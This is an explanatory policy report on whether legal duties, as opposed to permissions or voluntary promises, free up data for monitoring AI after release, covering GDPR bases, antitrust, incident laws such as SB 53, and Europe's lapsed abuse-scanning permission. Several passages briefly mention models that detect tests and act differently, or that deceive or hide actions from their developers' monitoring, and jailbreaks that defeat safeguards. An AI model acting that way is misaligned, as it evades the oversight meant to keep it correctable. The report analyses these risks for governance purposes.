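# How binding legal duties open access to the data needed to monitor AI after release

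## What monitoring after release needs, and the case for legal duties

Post-deployment monitoring of AI means gathering and analysing information about a system's use, failures and effects after its release. Regulators already monitor other products this way. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, tracks the effects of medicines across the population and can add warnings or take a drug off the market (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). For AI, companies hold most of the relevant records. These include usage data, which range from individual conversations to aggregate statistics, and incident data, which cover events where a system caused harm or nearly did.

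Companies release little of this material, partly for legal reasons. One argument for legislation is that a legal duty to share would remove obstacles that a voluntary promise leaves in place. That argument needs careful testing, because a law can also permit and protect sharing without requiring it.

### Why tests before release fall short

Developers now routinely test their models before releasing them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why these tests cannot establish how a system will behave in use. Their report, for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Most tests run in controlled settings, without the variety of real users and tasks. A model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a test that finds no problems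 has only sampled its behaviour. And some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Running tests more times helps with the randomness, and making them more realistic narrows the gap with real use. Detection is harder to deal with because it makes the test results themselves less reliable.

Systems also change once they are in use. Connecting a model to other software can extend its abilities in unpredictable ways, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) also point to interactions between AI systems, and to harms to society at large that no set of test questions can reveal. Suppose a model used to screen job applications slightly disfavours people with certain names. If many firms use the model, the same people are at a disadvantage at all of them. A test might catch the bias, but it could not show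 how many firms use the model.

A company also cannot detect every failure from its own servers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Three kinds of data, and who holds them

Who holds the data depends on the supply chain. A developer trains a model, a host runs it on servers and makes it available to customers, and an application provider builds the product that people use. Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information that arise along this chain.

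| Kind of data | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use: which businesses build on a model, and how heavily | The volume of requests coming from each industry | The host |
| Application use: what people do with a product | Conversation logs, or the share of requests that seek medical advice | The application provider; the host processes the same data |
| Incidents and impacts: failures, near misses and wider effects | A report that a hiring tool rejected applicants because of their names | Nobody in full: companies hold complaints and logs, while affected people and outside observers often see the harm |

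Sometimes one company fills every role, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and sometimes the roles are split between companies. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives the learners' data. The host processes those data too, but users and application providers often expect it to keep them private. A developer that neither hosts its model nor sells a product built on it may see very little. The extreme case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When people run one on their own machines, no large company has usage records to hand over. A duty on developers alone would therefore miss much of the data about how models are used.

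The three kinds of data are most useful in combination. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts cannot show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used. If reports about a chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be using it, and only usage data can show which. Finding the cause of an incident requires more detail, such as logs of what the user asked and what the system did. Different organisations hold these data, so combining them requires at least one organisation to share data with another.

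### What keeps the data inside companies

Privacy law is the most obvious obstacle. People confide in chatbots, and in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya observe that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. Confidentiality promises to business customers can also block sharing. Removing names only partly protects privacy, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from the remaining data. A privacy exception is a provision in privacy law that allows a disclosure the law would otherwise forbid.

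Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts what rivals may tell each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety, even if their fears are unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. An antitrust exemption, or safe harbor, would address this problem by establishing that specified cooperation between competitors does not breach competition law.

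Companies also worry about liability. If a company describes its own failure in writing, a regulator or an injured person's lawyer may later use that document against it. A liability shield addresses this by limiting lawsuits or penalties over the act of sharing, or by limiting the use of the shared material as evidence.

Companies that share data also risk losing secrecy. Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, and a breakdown of usage by industry or region could show competitors where to find customers. Attackers could also learn from details of misuse. A confidentiality rule limits what the recipient may publish or pass on, and how it may use the data. But Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests and public safety have come into conflict where governments have promised companies full confidentiality.

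Even with all four obstacles gone, a company might prefer to say nothing about a failure, because the news can drive away customers and attract scrutiny. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and some thought that certain companies had reasons to hide information that would be useful to society. Pratt and Tanjaya found that, as of November 2024, model providers had not adopted systematic incident reporting to third parties. That finding does not establish the cause, because fear of lawsuits and fear of bad publicity would both lead a company to stay silent. A company protecting its reputation also has good reason to blame the law for its silence.

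### Duty, permission and commitment

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, discovers that its model deceived the company's monitoring system during a customer's ordinary use. Nobody was hurt, but the incident suggests a markedly higher risk of catastrophe. The company could report the incident to a government agency.

Under a binding legal duty, a company must report an incident to the agency or face legal consequences. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, imposes such a duty, with a 15-day deadline. A statutory permission would allow or protect the same report without requiring it, for example by barring lawsuits over it. Under a voluntary commitment, the company has promised to report incidents although no law compels it to. Breaking that promise may embarrass the company, but keeping it may still be unlawful if the report includes a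 customer's personal data and no privacy exception applies.

The difference between a duty and a permission already matters for private conversations with chatbots. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which companies alert the police without being asked. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. It only permits communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and Cheon and colleagues leave open whether that provision directly covers chatbots. Companies have made different choices. In September 2026, Anthropic contacted the authorities about a woman in Florida who had told its chatbot, Claude, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account used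 for conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The two cases differ too much to prove that a duty works better, and the June 2025 conversations may not have amounted to a legal emergency. But the cases do illustrate that when the law permits disclosure without requiring it, the company decides. None of the six US companies whose policies Cheon and colleagues studied published the specific factual thresholds that would lead it to call the police.

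### Reporting an incident and sharing information

Incident reporting means notifying an authority of an event that meets a defined threshold. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, governments or researchers, often before anything goes wrong. The distinction comes from *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 those companies signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they learn only for safety and security.

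Reporting is usually compulsory and sharing is usually voluntary, but a company can report an incident when no law requires it to, and a legislature could in principle require regular sharing.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, so near misses fit awkwardly under its reporting duty. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and warns that broad reporting mandates could discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. If joining a discussion can trigger a duty to report, companies will sensibly say less in it. The Forum represents companies that would bear such duties, and it doesn't measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible. A reporting duty triggered by harm also doesn't release the routine usage data needed to judge how common harmful events are.

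### The argument and its rival

With these terms in place, the case for a legal duty runs as follows:

1. Monitoring after release needs data that companies hold.
2. Legal risk leads companies to keep back some data that they would otherwise share.
3. The laws that create this risk make exceptions for disclosures that the law requires, or protect companies that make them.
4. A voluntary promise does not bring a disclosure within those exceptions and protections.
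5. Therefore a binding legal duty can release data that a promise cannot.

Premise 1 is fairly secure, though outsiders can collect some data themselves. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and researchers have collected conversations that users agreed to donate. But people who knowingly share their conversations may not be typical users, and investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from a survey.

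Premise 2 is an empirical claim about what companies would do if the risk disappeared, and it is hard for outsiders to check. Felstead shows why even a mistaken fear of that risk could matter, but this doesn't establish how much data the fear holds back.

The next two premises are about law, and they may hold for some legal obstacles but not others. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, writes that sharing sensitive commercial information with governments or the public, rather than privately with selected competitors, should raise no antitrust concern. If the same is true of data gathered after release, a duty to report to a regulator removes no competition obstacle, since competition law didn't prevent the sharing. Premise 4 holds because a company's promise to share data can't lift a legal prohibition on sharing it, but a promise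 is enough where no law stands in the way. Payment companies supply the UK's Office for National Statistics with aggregated data, which Stein and colleagues offer as a model of voluntary cooperation with AI companies, though the office can also compel businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Conclusion 5 therefore covers only the data that legal risk holds back.

A legal duty makes disclosure lawful or safer, and it also takes away the company's choice. A more serious difficulty is that premises 2 to 4 rely only on the first effect. They describe a company that would share if the law let it, and such a company does not need to be forced. A rival hypothesis is therefore that a statutory permission with the same exceptions and protections would release the data just as well. Felstead's proposals for US antitrust law are closer to a permission than a duty, since they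 would make cooperation between AI companies safer without requiring it. A permission might also preserve the trust that continued exchange depends on.

The choice between permitting and requiring disclosure depends largely on how much companies gain commercially from withholding data. A permission should release about as much data as a duty if legal risk is the main obstacle, but it changes little if companies withhold data because disclosure would hurt them, in which case any gain from a duty comes from compulsion. Stein and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to secure broader compliance, whereas voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill and may give governments a skewed picture of the industry. They also warn that a company required to report how much misuse it finds has a reason to look less hard, and that a government must know enough to ask for the right data. The best evidence would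 come from an industry in which a law first permitted companies to share certain data and later required it, so that the amount released under each rule could be compared.

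## What AI companies share without being required to

A legal duty can only add data that companies would otherwise withhold, so the case for one depends on how much they already release. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

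### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average is slightly inflated because many companies that make no audio or images received full marks for the commitment to label such material.

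The results on information sharing are weaker than the average suggests. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine showed evidence of sharing with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing non-public information with a government. They earned that point through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Officials can use this access to learn what a model can do, but not how the public uses it.

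A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have briefed officials in private. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without making any promises. But more than a year after most of them signed, an outsider could not tell whether the majority were sharing safety information with any government.

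A broader measure suggests that legal risk is not the whole explanation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new indicators and a different set of companies may account for part of the fall. Usage after release and its effects were among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. All three are American, so national law does little to explain the 81-point gap. The comparison is rough, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and the index also covers topics like training data. Still, Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency. If they are right, a law that only permitted disclosure would do little to make the least open companies disclose more.

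### What companies disclose about incidents

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and the other six received a D+ or lower. These grades combine ten indicators, including lobbying on safety laws, so they don't measure incident reporting specifically. The table gives the more specific evidence behind the grades for the six American and European companies. It omits the three Chinese companies because they already have reporting duties under Chinese law.

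| Company | What it says about notifying governments | What it publishes about misuse or incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has procedures for reporting incidents within the deadlines in California and EU law | Misuse reports in March, August and November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Has no written requirement to notify anyone if testing shows that a model exceeds its own limit for unacceptable risk | Regular reports on malicious uses since February 2024 |
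| Google DeepMind | Aims to share relevant information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | A report on misuse of its Gemini model in January 2025 |
| Meta | Will give authorities summaries of some risk assessments "as appropriate" | Says it would update a safety report after a major incident |
| xAI | Nothing found | A general aim of transparency about risk management |
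| Mistral | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Several of these entries concern dangerous capabilities that a company finds in testing rather than failures in use. Anthropic's procedures do cover incidents. An earlier Future of Life Institute review, from November 2025, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's document followed in 2026 and sets out how the company will comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, so the clearest improvement in the table came with a legal duty. However, this is one company's document, and others may have procedures they haven't published.

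Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents on the practices of 13 providers. It rated progress on incident reporting as moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest. Companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, as US law requires of online services, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. This contrast supports a legal duty to report, though the law may not fully explain it, because abuse material is easier to define than, say, harmful medical advice, and companies have little commercial reason to resist reporting it.

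The AI Incident Database, which people outside the AI companies maintain, collects public reports of harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The total depends on how widely people use AI and on what journalists and others notice.

### What leading developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 allows its six members to exchange information that none of them would publish. It covers three categories:

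- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The agreement lists nine things a recipient may do with such information, including improving its own safeguards and creating training examples that close a known safety gap. This confidentiality rule is contractual, so it binds the companies that signed but can't stop a court or regulator from demanding the same material.

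The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members have shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks. It also reports that the Forum has used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum's May 2026 brief adds that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document states how many items the members shared, which companies contributed or what they fixed, so outsiders cannot verify the results.

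The agreement also leaves out most of the data needed for monitoring, including ordinary usage data and information about everyday harms such as a biased hiring tool. Companies share the information with competitors but not with the public or regulators. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers and may set up channels to governments.

The agreement is evidence for both sides of the argument about legal duties. Six competitors agreed to exchange sensitive information without any law requiring it, so legal risk did not stop them. But they limited the exchange narrowly and used legal safeguards designed to comply with competition law. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow because tightly defined categories bring together the technical teams who can use the information. Legal caution may have contributed too, but nothing the Forum has published shows how much each reason mattered.

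### Would reporting duties make companies share less?

How far reporting duties would discourage sharing, as the Forum fears, depends on what triggers them. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's trained parameters without permission, and the breach causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
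- a model deceives its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A newly discovered jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not on the list of incidents developers must report. Most of what the members have agreed to exchange should therefore fall outside the duty. When an incident does qualify, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not it tells anyone at the Forum. If it tells no one there, fewer people would be able to notice that a report was missing.

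The warning applies more strongly to the company that receives information. Suppose one member tells another about a way that models conceal their actions from monitoring software. The second company searches its logs and finds that its own model did the same thing last month. It may now have to report an incident that it would otherwise never have discovered. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, and that period can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The law is meant to produce such reports for the public's benefit, but a company that wants to avoid making them has a reason not to ask its competitors what they have found.

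Experience so far doesn't show whether the Forum's members have become more guarded since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February and May, the Forum described a successful exchange that it intended to expand, but such announcements might not reveal a change. A better test would compare the number and detail of the items shared before and after the law took effect, but the Forum has not published those figures.

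### Usage statistics without the conversations

Companies have made more progress with usage data, and Partnership on AI rates the leaders' progress as significant. It also finds that providers that host their own services can study how people use them without compromising privacy. If a company can publish a statistic without revealing anyone's personal data, it doesn't need an exception from privacy law to publish it.

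Anthropic's system for this is called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, under instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are similar.
3. The system drops any group that contains too few people or conversations.
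4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further automated check looks for private details that have slipped through.
5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore without seeing the conversations.

Suppose 4,000 people ask for help with a CV, and three people in one village ask about a chemical leak at the local factory. Analysts would see the first group and its size but not the second group, because even a careful description might identify the three people.

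Researchers applied Clio to one million conversations with Claude. Clio can expose abuse that is invisible in any single conversation. In one case, it revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines.

For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal identifiers, and a model sorted the messages into categories the researchers had chosen in advance. No researcher read the messages. To study how use varied with occupation, the team worked in a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

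Minimum group sizes make safety monitoring harder. The rule that hides the three villagers would also hide three people who got the same dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. Rare failures are often what investigators most want to find, so better usage statistics cannot replace incident reports.

### Consent and donated conversations

For these studies, OpenAI left out users who had opted out of having their messages train its models and included everyone else in the sample by default. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) took the stricter approach of asking first. They offered free access to ChatGPT through their own website to users who agreed to have their messages collected and published. Other researchers can read the resulting collection of about a million conversations in full.

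WildChat also illustrates why donors may not be typical users. The researchers ran their chatbot on a platform popular with software developers and didn't require an account. They caution that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. The collection is valuable for studying what can happen in a conversation, but a poor basis for estimating how often it happens among ordinary users. Donors can also consent only for themselves, not for a sick relative they discuss, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

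### The gaps that remain

Voluntary data are incomplete because each company decides what to release. OpenAI's reports on malicious use describe operations the company detected and chose to write about. Its usage study covered personal accounts and left out the plans it sells to businesses. Many companies publish much less than OpenAI.

The figures companies share are hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages are about computer programming, and they compare this with an Anthropic finding of 33% for Claude. But the first figure is a share of all messages, while the second is a share of work-related conversations. Claude's users probably do write more code, though we can't tell how much more from these figures.

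Outsiders also cannot check the results, because the privacy protections that keep analysts away from the conversations prevent anyone else from repeating the analysis on the original data. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

Privacy law does not obviously prevent companies from fixing the first two problems. A company that already publishes aggregate statistics could extend them to cover its business customers, with their agreement, or use the same categories as its competitors. If it chooses not to, only compulsion would help. A legal duty could require every company to count the same things in the same way.

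To trace the cause of a single failure, such as chatbot advice that leads to an injury, an investigator needs the conversation, the version of the model that answered, and a record of any safety filter that activated or failed to. A donated transcript would supply only the conversation, and the methods behind the usage studies deliberately remove the link to individuals. Anthropic's own safety staff can, under strict controls, trace some of Clio's findings back to particular accounts, but outsiders cannot. Passing those records to a regulator would disclose personal data, so privacy law determines whether the company may do it.

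## European privacy law: when a legal obligation permits disclosure

An AI company needs a lawful basis to send a regulator a European user's conversation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one for storing, analysing or disclosing any information about an identifiable person, even if the person isn't named. Fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

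Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman in France to stop taking her heart medicine, and she collapses. The company wants to send the conversation to a safety regulator. Article 6 of the GDPR offers six lawful bases. Her consent would be one, but she may refuse or be too ill to give it. Protecting someone's life is another, and it could cover a call to an ambulance, though hardly a report written weeks later. The company's contract with her covers only what it must do to provide the service. That leaves three possibilities:

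- **Legal obligation**, Article 6(1)(c): a law requires the company to make the disclosure.
- **Public task**, Article 6(1)(e): a law gives the company a task in the public interest, and the disclosure is necessary for it.
- **Legitimate interests**, Article 6(1)(f): the company or someone else has a good reason for the disclosure, and the user's own interests do not override it.

Only the legal obligation basis requires a duty, so the argument for duties depends on how well the other two work without one.

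### What counts as a legal obligation

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a use of personal data that is "necessary for compliance with a legal obligation to which the controller is subject". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, and that law must set the purpose of the use, serve a public interest and be proportionate. It must also be clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply to them.

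A company's promise, such as a commitment to the White House, is not a legal obligation in this sense because the company remains free to break it. The EU's privacy regulators wrote in a 2014 opinion that the controller must have no choice about whether to comply. They said an internet provider cannot rely on a legal obligation if it monitors its customers for illegal downloads without a specific duty to do so. The opinion predates the GDPR but interprets almost identical wording.

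*GDPR six legal bases for processing refresher*, a training handout, states that the legal obligation basis does not apply to contractual obligations. The members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore could not use their information-sharing agreement as a legal obligation to exchange users' conversations.

A foreign statute does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR because Article 6(3) recognises only EU and member-state law. In 2006 European regulators applied the same reasoning to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US statute that requires companies to set up channels for whistleblowers. A developer that must report an incident under California's SB 53 would therefore need a different legal basis for including a European user's messages in the report, as well as a lawful way to send them to the United States. It could often avoid the problem by describing the incident without the messages.

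Even a valid European duty covers less than it might appear to. Thomas Helbing's *Legal Obligation (Article 6(1)(c) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, sets out limits that matter for AI:

- **The duty must bind the company that uses the data.** If a law obliges only a model's developer to report incidents, a language-learning company that built its product on the model cannot rely on that duty to hand over its learners' conversations.
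- **The duty must concern the data directly.** A general instruction to make AI safe would probably not authorise a company to disclose chat logs.
- **The company may do only what the duty requires.** A duty to report serious incidents doesn't justify keeping every conversation as a precaution, in case one turns out to matter.

Courts can also reject the law that creates the duty. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law under which officials published declarations of interests online. The Court accepted fighting corruption as a legitimate aim but held that publishing the names of people's partners went further than strictly necessary. In 2014 it struck down an entire EU directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of practically everyone's calls. A monitoring law that demanded every European chatbot conversation would face the same objection.

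### Sensitive data need more than a duty

The French woman's conversation concerns her health, so Article 9 applies as well. It prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other sensitive matters unless a specific exception applies. It also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, which are common in chat logs. In the Lithuanian case, the Court reasoned that a partner's name can disclose someone's sexual orientation.

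Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers sensitive data such as health records, has no exception for legitimate interests and no general exception for legal obligations. A statute that satisfies Article 6 may therefore still not permit disclosure of this data. The most relevant exceptions cover substantial public interest, public health and scientific research. Each depends on EU or member-state law with safeguards for the people concerned. Article 10 has a similar rule for data about criminal offences, which matters for reports about misuse.

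A company's promise is almost never enough to justify disclosing sensitive data. These exceptions require a law that provides a basis for the use, but they do not say the law must compel it. A carefully drafted law that permits disclosure could therefore give a regulator access to the woman's conversation, when a badly drafted duty to disclose might not. On this point, European law supports legislating more clearly than it supports making disclosure mandatory.

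### How far a company can go without a duty

For data that are not sensitive, the main alternative to a legal duty as a legal basis is legitimate interests. The company must have a lawful and genuine interest and need the data for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that no statute has to recognise the interest in advance, and that even a commercial interest can qualify. That year the European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national privacy regulators, also accepted that detecting security threats could be a legitimate interest in developing an AI system.

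A company investigating why its own chatbot gave bad advice therefore has a plausible legal basis. Sharing selected records with an outside specialist might also qualify, especially if the company removes names and the specialist signs a confidentiality agreement. So a disclosure that a company has only promised voluntarily may still fall within the law's exceptions, though the promise itself does not help it qualify.

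In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, rely on legitimate interests to share information with law enforcement to prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because this aim was unrelated to its commercial activity. A legal obligation, however, could justify the sharing. This is the strongest support in European case law for the claim that a legal duty can permit disclosures that a company could not lawfully make voluntarily.

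The ruling has limits. Under a recital in the GDPR, a company has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. The law probably distinguishes a company that comes across a threat from one that systematically gathers evidence for the police. An AI company reporting a fault in its own product differs from both, since product safety is part of its business. The Court has not decided such a case, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to wait until it has a legal duty to report.

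The two bases also give users different rights:

| Question | Legal obligation | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| Who weighs privacy against the reason for disclosure? | Mainly the legislature, subject to review by the courts | The company, which must be able to defend its decision |
| Can the user object? | The general right to object does not apply | Yes, for reasons relating to their situation; the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds |
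| Can the user have the data erased? | Not while the obligation requires the company to use them | Often, if the objection succeeds |
| May the company use the data for a new purpose? | Yes, if the law meets the GDPR's tests of necessity and proportionality | Only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one |

The right to object could distort monitoring. If people who discuss embarrassing or illegal matters object more often, the remaining records will make those conversations look rarer than they are. A legal duty to disclose avoids this, and it spares the company from defending its own balancing of interests each time. A company that wants to share data but fears a fine would benefit most from that certainty.

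Legislators could provide some of the certainty of a legal obligation without compelling disclosure. Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR allows EU or national law to give a private company a task in the public interest, such as passing safety records to a research institute. Users would keep their right to object, but the company would not have to identify a legitimate interest of its own. Legal duties and legitimate interests can also coexist, and a recital to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, mentions both as possible grounds for handling personal data.

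The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, had not changed these rules by late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament were still to come. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. Its position would make personal data more readily available for training AI, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes". Making data easier to use for training would not in itself authorise a company to give conversations to a regulator. The AI Act changes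 that won final approval in June 2026, described in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), were a separate measure.

### What happened when scanning lost its legal basis

Europe has twice removed a legal permission that companies relied on to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. The first removal, in 2020, was accidental, and the second, in 2026, resulted from political deadlock. The simplest scanning method turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.

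Until 21 December 2020, only the GDPR governed this voluntary scanning. Webmail and messaging services then came under the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that protects the confidentiality of communications. The directive has no exception for a company's legitimate interests. Member states could create exceptions for fighting child abuse, but not all had.

Most reports of such material go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes them to police around the world. NCMEC (2022) compared EU-related reports before and after the change and found that they fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in six weeks and 58% in 18 weeks. NCMEC acknowledges that other factors can affect the figures. But a general decline in abuse reports cannot explain the fall, because reports worldwide rose by 35% between 2020 and 2021, from 21.8 million to 29.4 million,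 while those made available to EU countries fell by 47%, from about 1,046,000 to 556,000.

Companies reacted differently to the same legal risk. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo publicly committed to continue scanning. Facebook, which had submitted more than 90% of reports to NCMEC in 2020, switched off some of its detection tools in Europe. One large company can therefore remove much of the data by scaling back its scanning, even if most of its competitors continue.

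The US duty to report known abuse material remained in force throughout the episode, but companies filed fewer reports because they were searching less. An AI incident law could fail in the same way if it required companies to report dangerous conversations but gave them no lawful basis for finding them.

The EU responded with a temporary derogation, a rule that suspends part of another law, which allowed voluntary scanning from 2 August 2021. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, the downward trend nevertheless continued through 2021. Companies may have needed time to restart their systems, or some may have decided not to. The derogation did not require them to resume scanning. The European Commission also struggled to measure the derogation's effect because platforms reported their activities inconsistently. In a report reproduced by EU Monitor, the five providers gave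 widely differing accounts of the types and volumes of data they had processed.

### The second gap, in 2026

The EU extended the derogation once, but talks on a further extension failed on 16 March 2026, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported. The derogation expired on 3 April. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office warned of a drastic fall in tips.

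That fall did not appear in the early German figures. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) published police figures showing that they still received more than 10,000 tips a month. The total had dropped slightly, but it often fluctuates, and the police had found no concrete link to the derogation's expiry. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, relying on other grounds that included the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service.

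The evidence is too thin to support Meister's conclusion that the derogation was unnecessary, since it covers one country and less than three months. The president of the same police force told reporters about a "noticeable decrease", according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. Both statements could be true if the decrease was noticeable but within the normal range. Only slightly more than half of the tips concerned potentially criminal material, so the number of tips is an imperfect measure of useful information. The fact that scanning continued also does not prove that it was legal.

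Meta, Facebook's parent company, cut back its scanning of messages when it first lost legal cover in 2020, but carried on when it lost cover again in 2026. It may have judged enforcement less likely the second time, or feared more criticism if it stopped. The effect of legal risk depends on how companies assess it, so a gap in the law doesn't reduce sharing by a predictable amount. The two falls are also hard to compare because Meta began encrypting personal messages on Messenger by default in December 2023, which left fewer messages for it to scan.

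The EU restored the permission in July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028, according to the IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The European Commission said the restored permission is not retroactive, so it does not protect companies for scanning they did during the gap.

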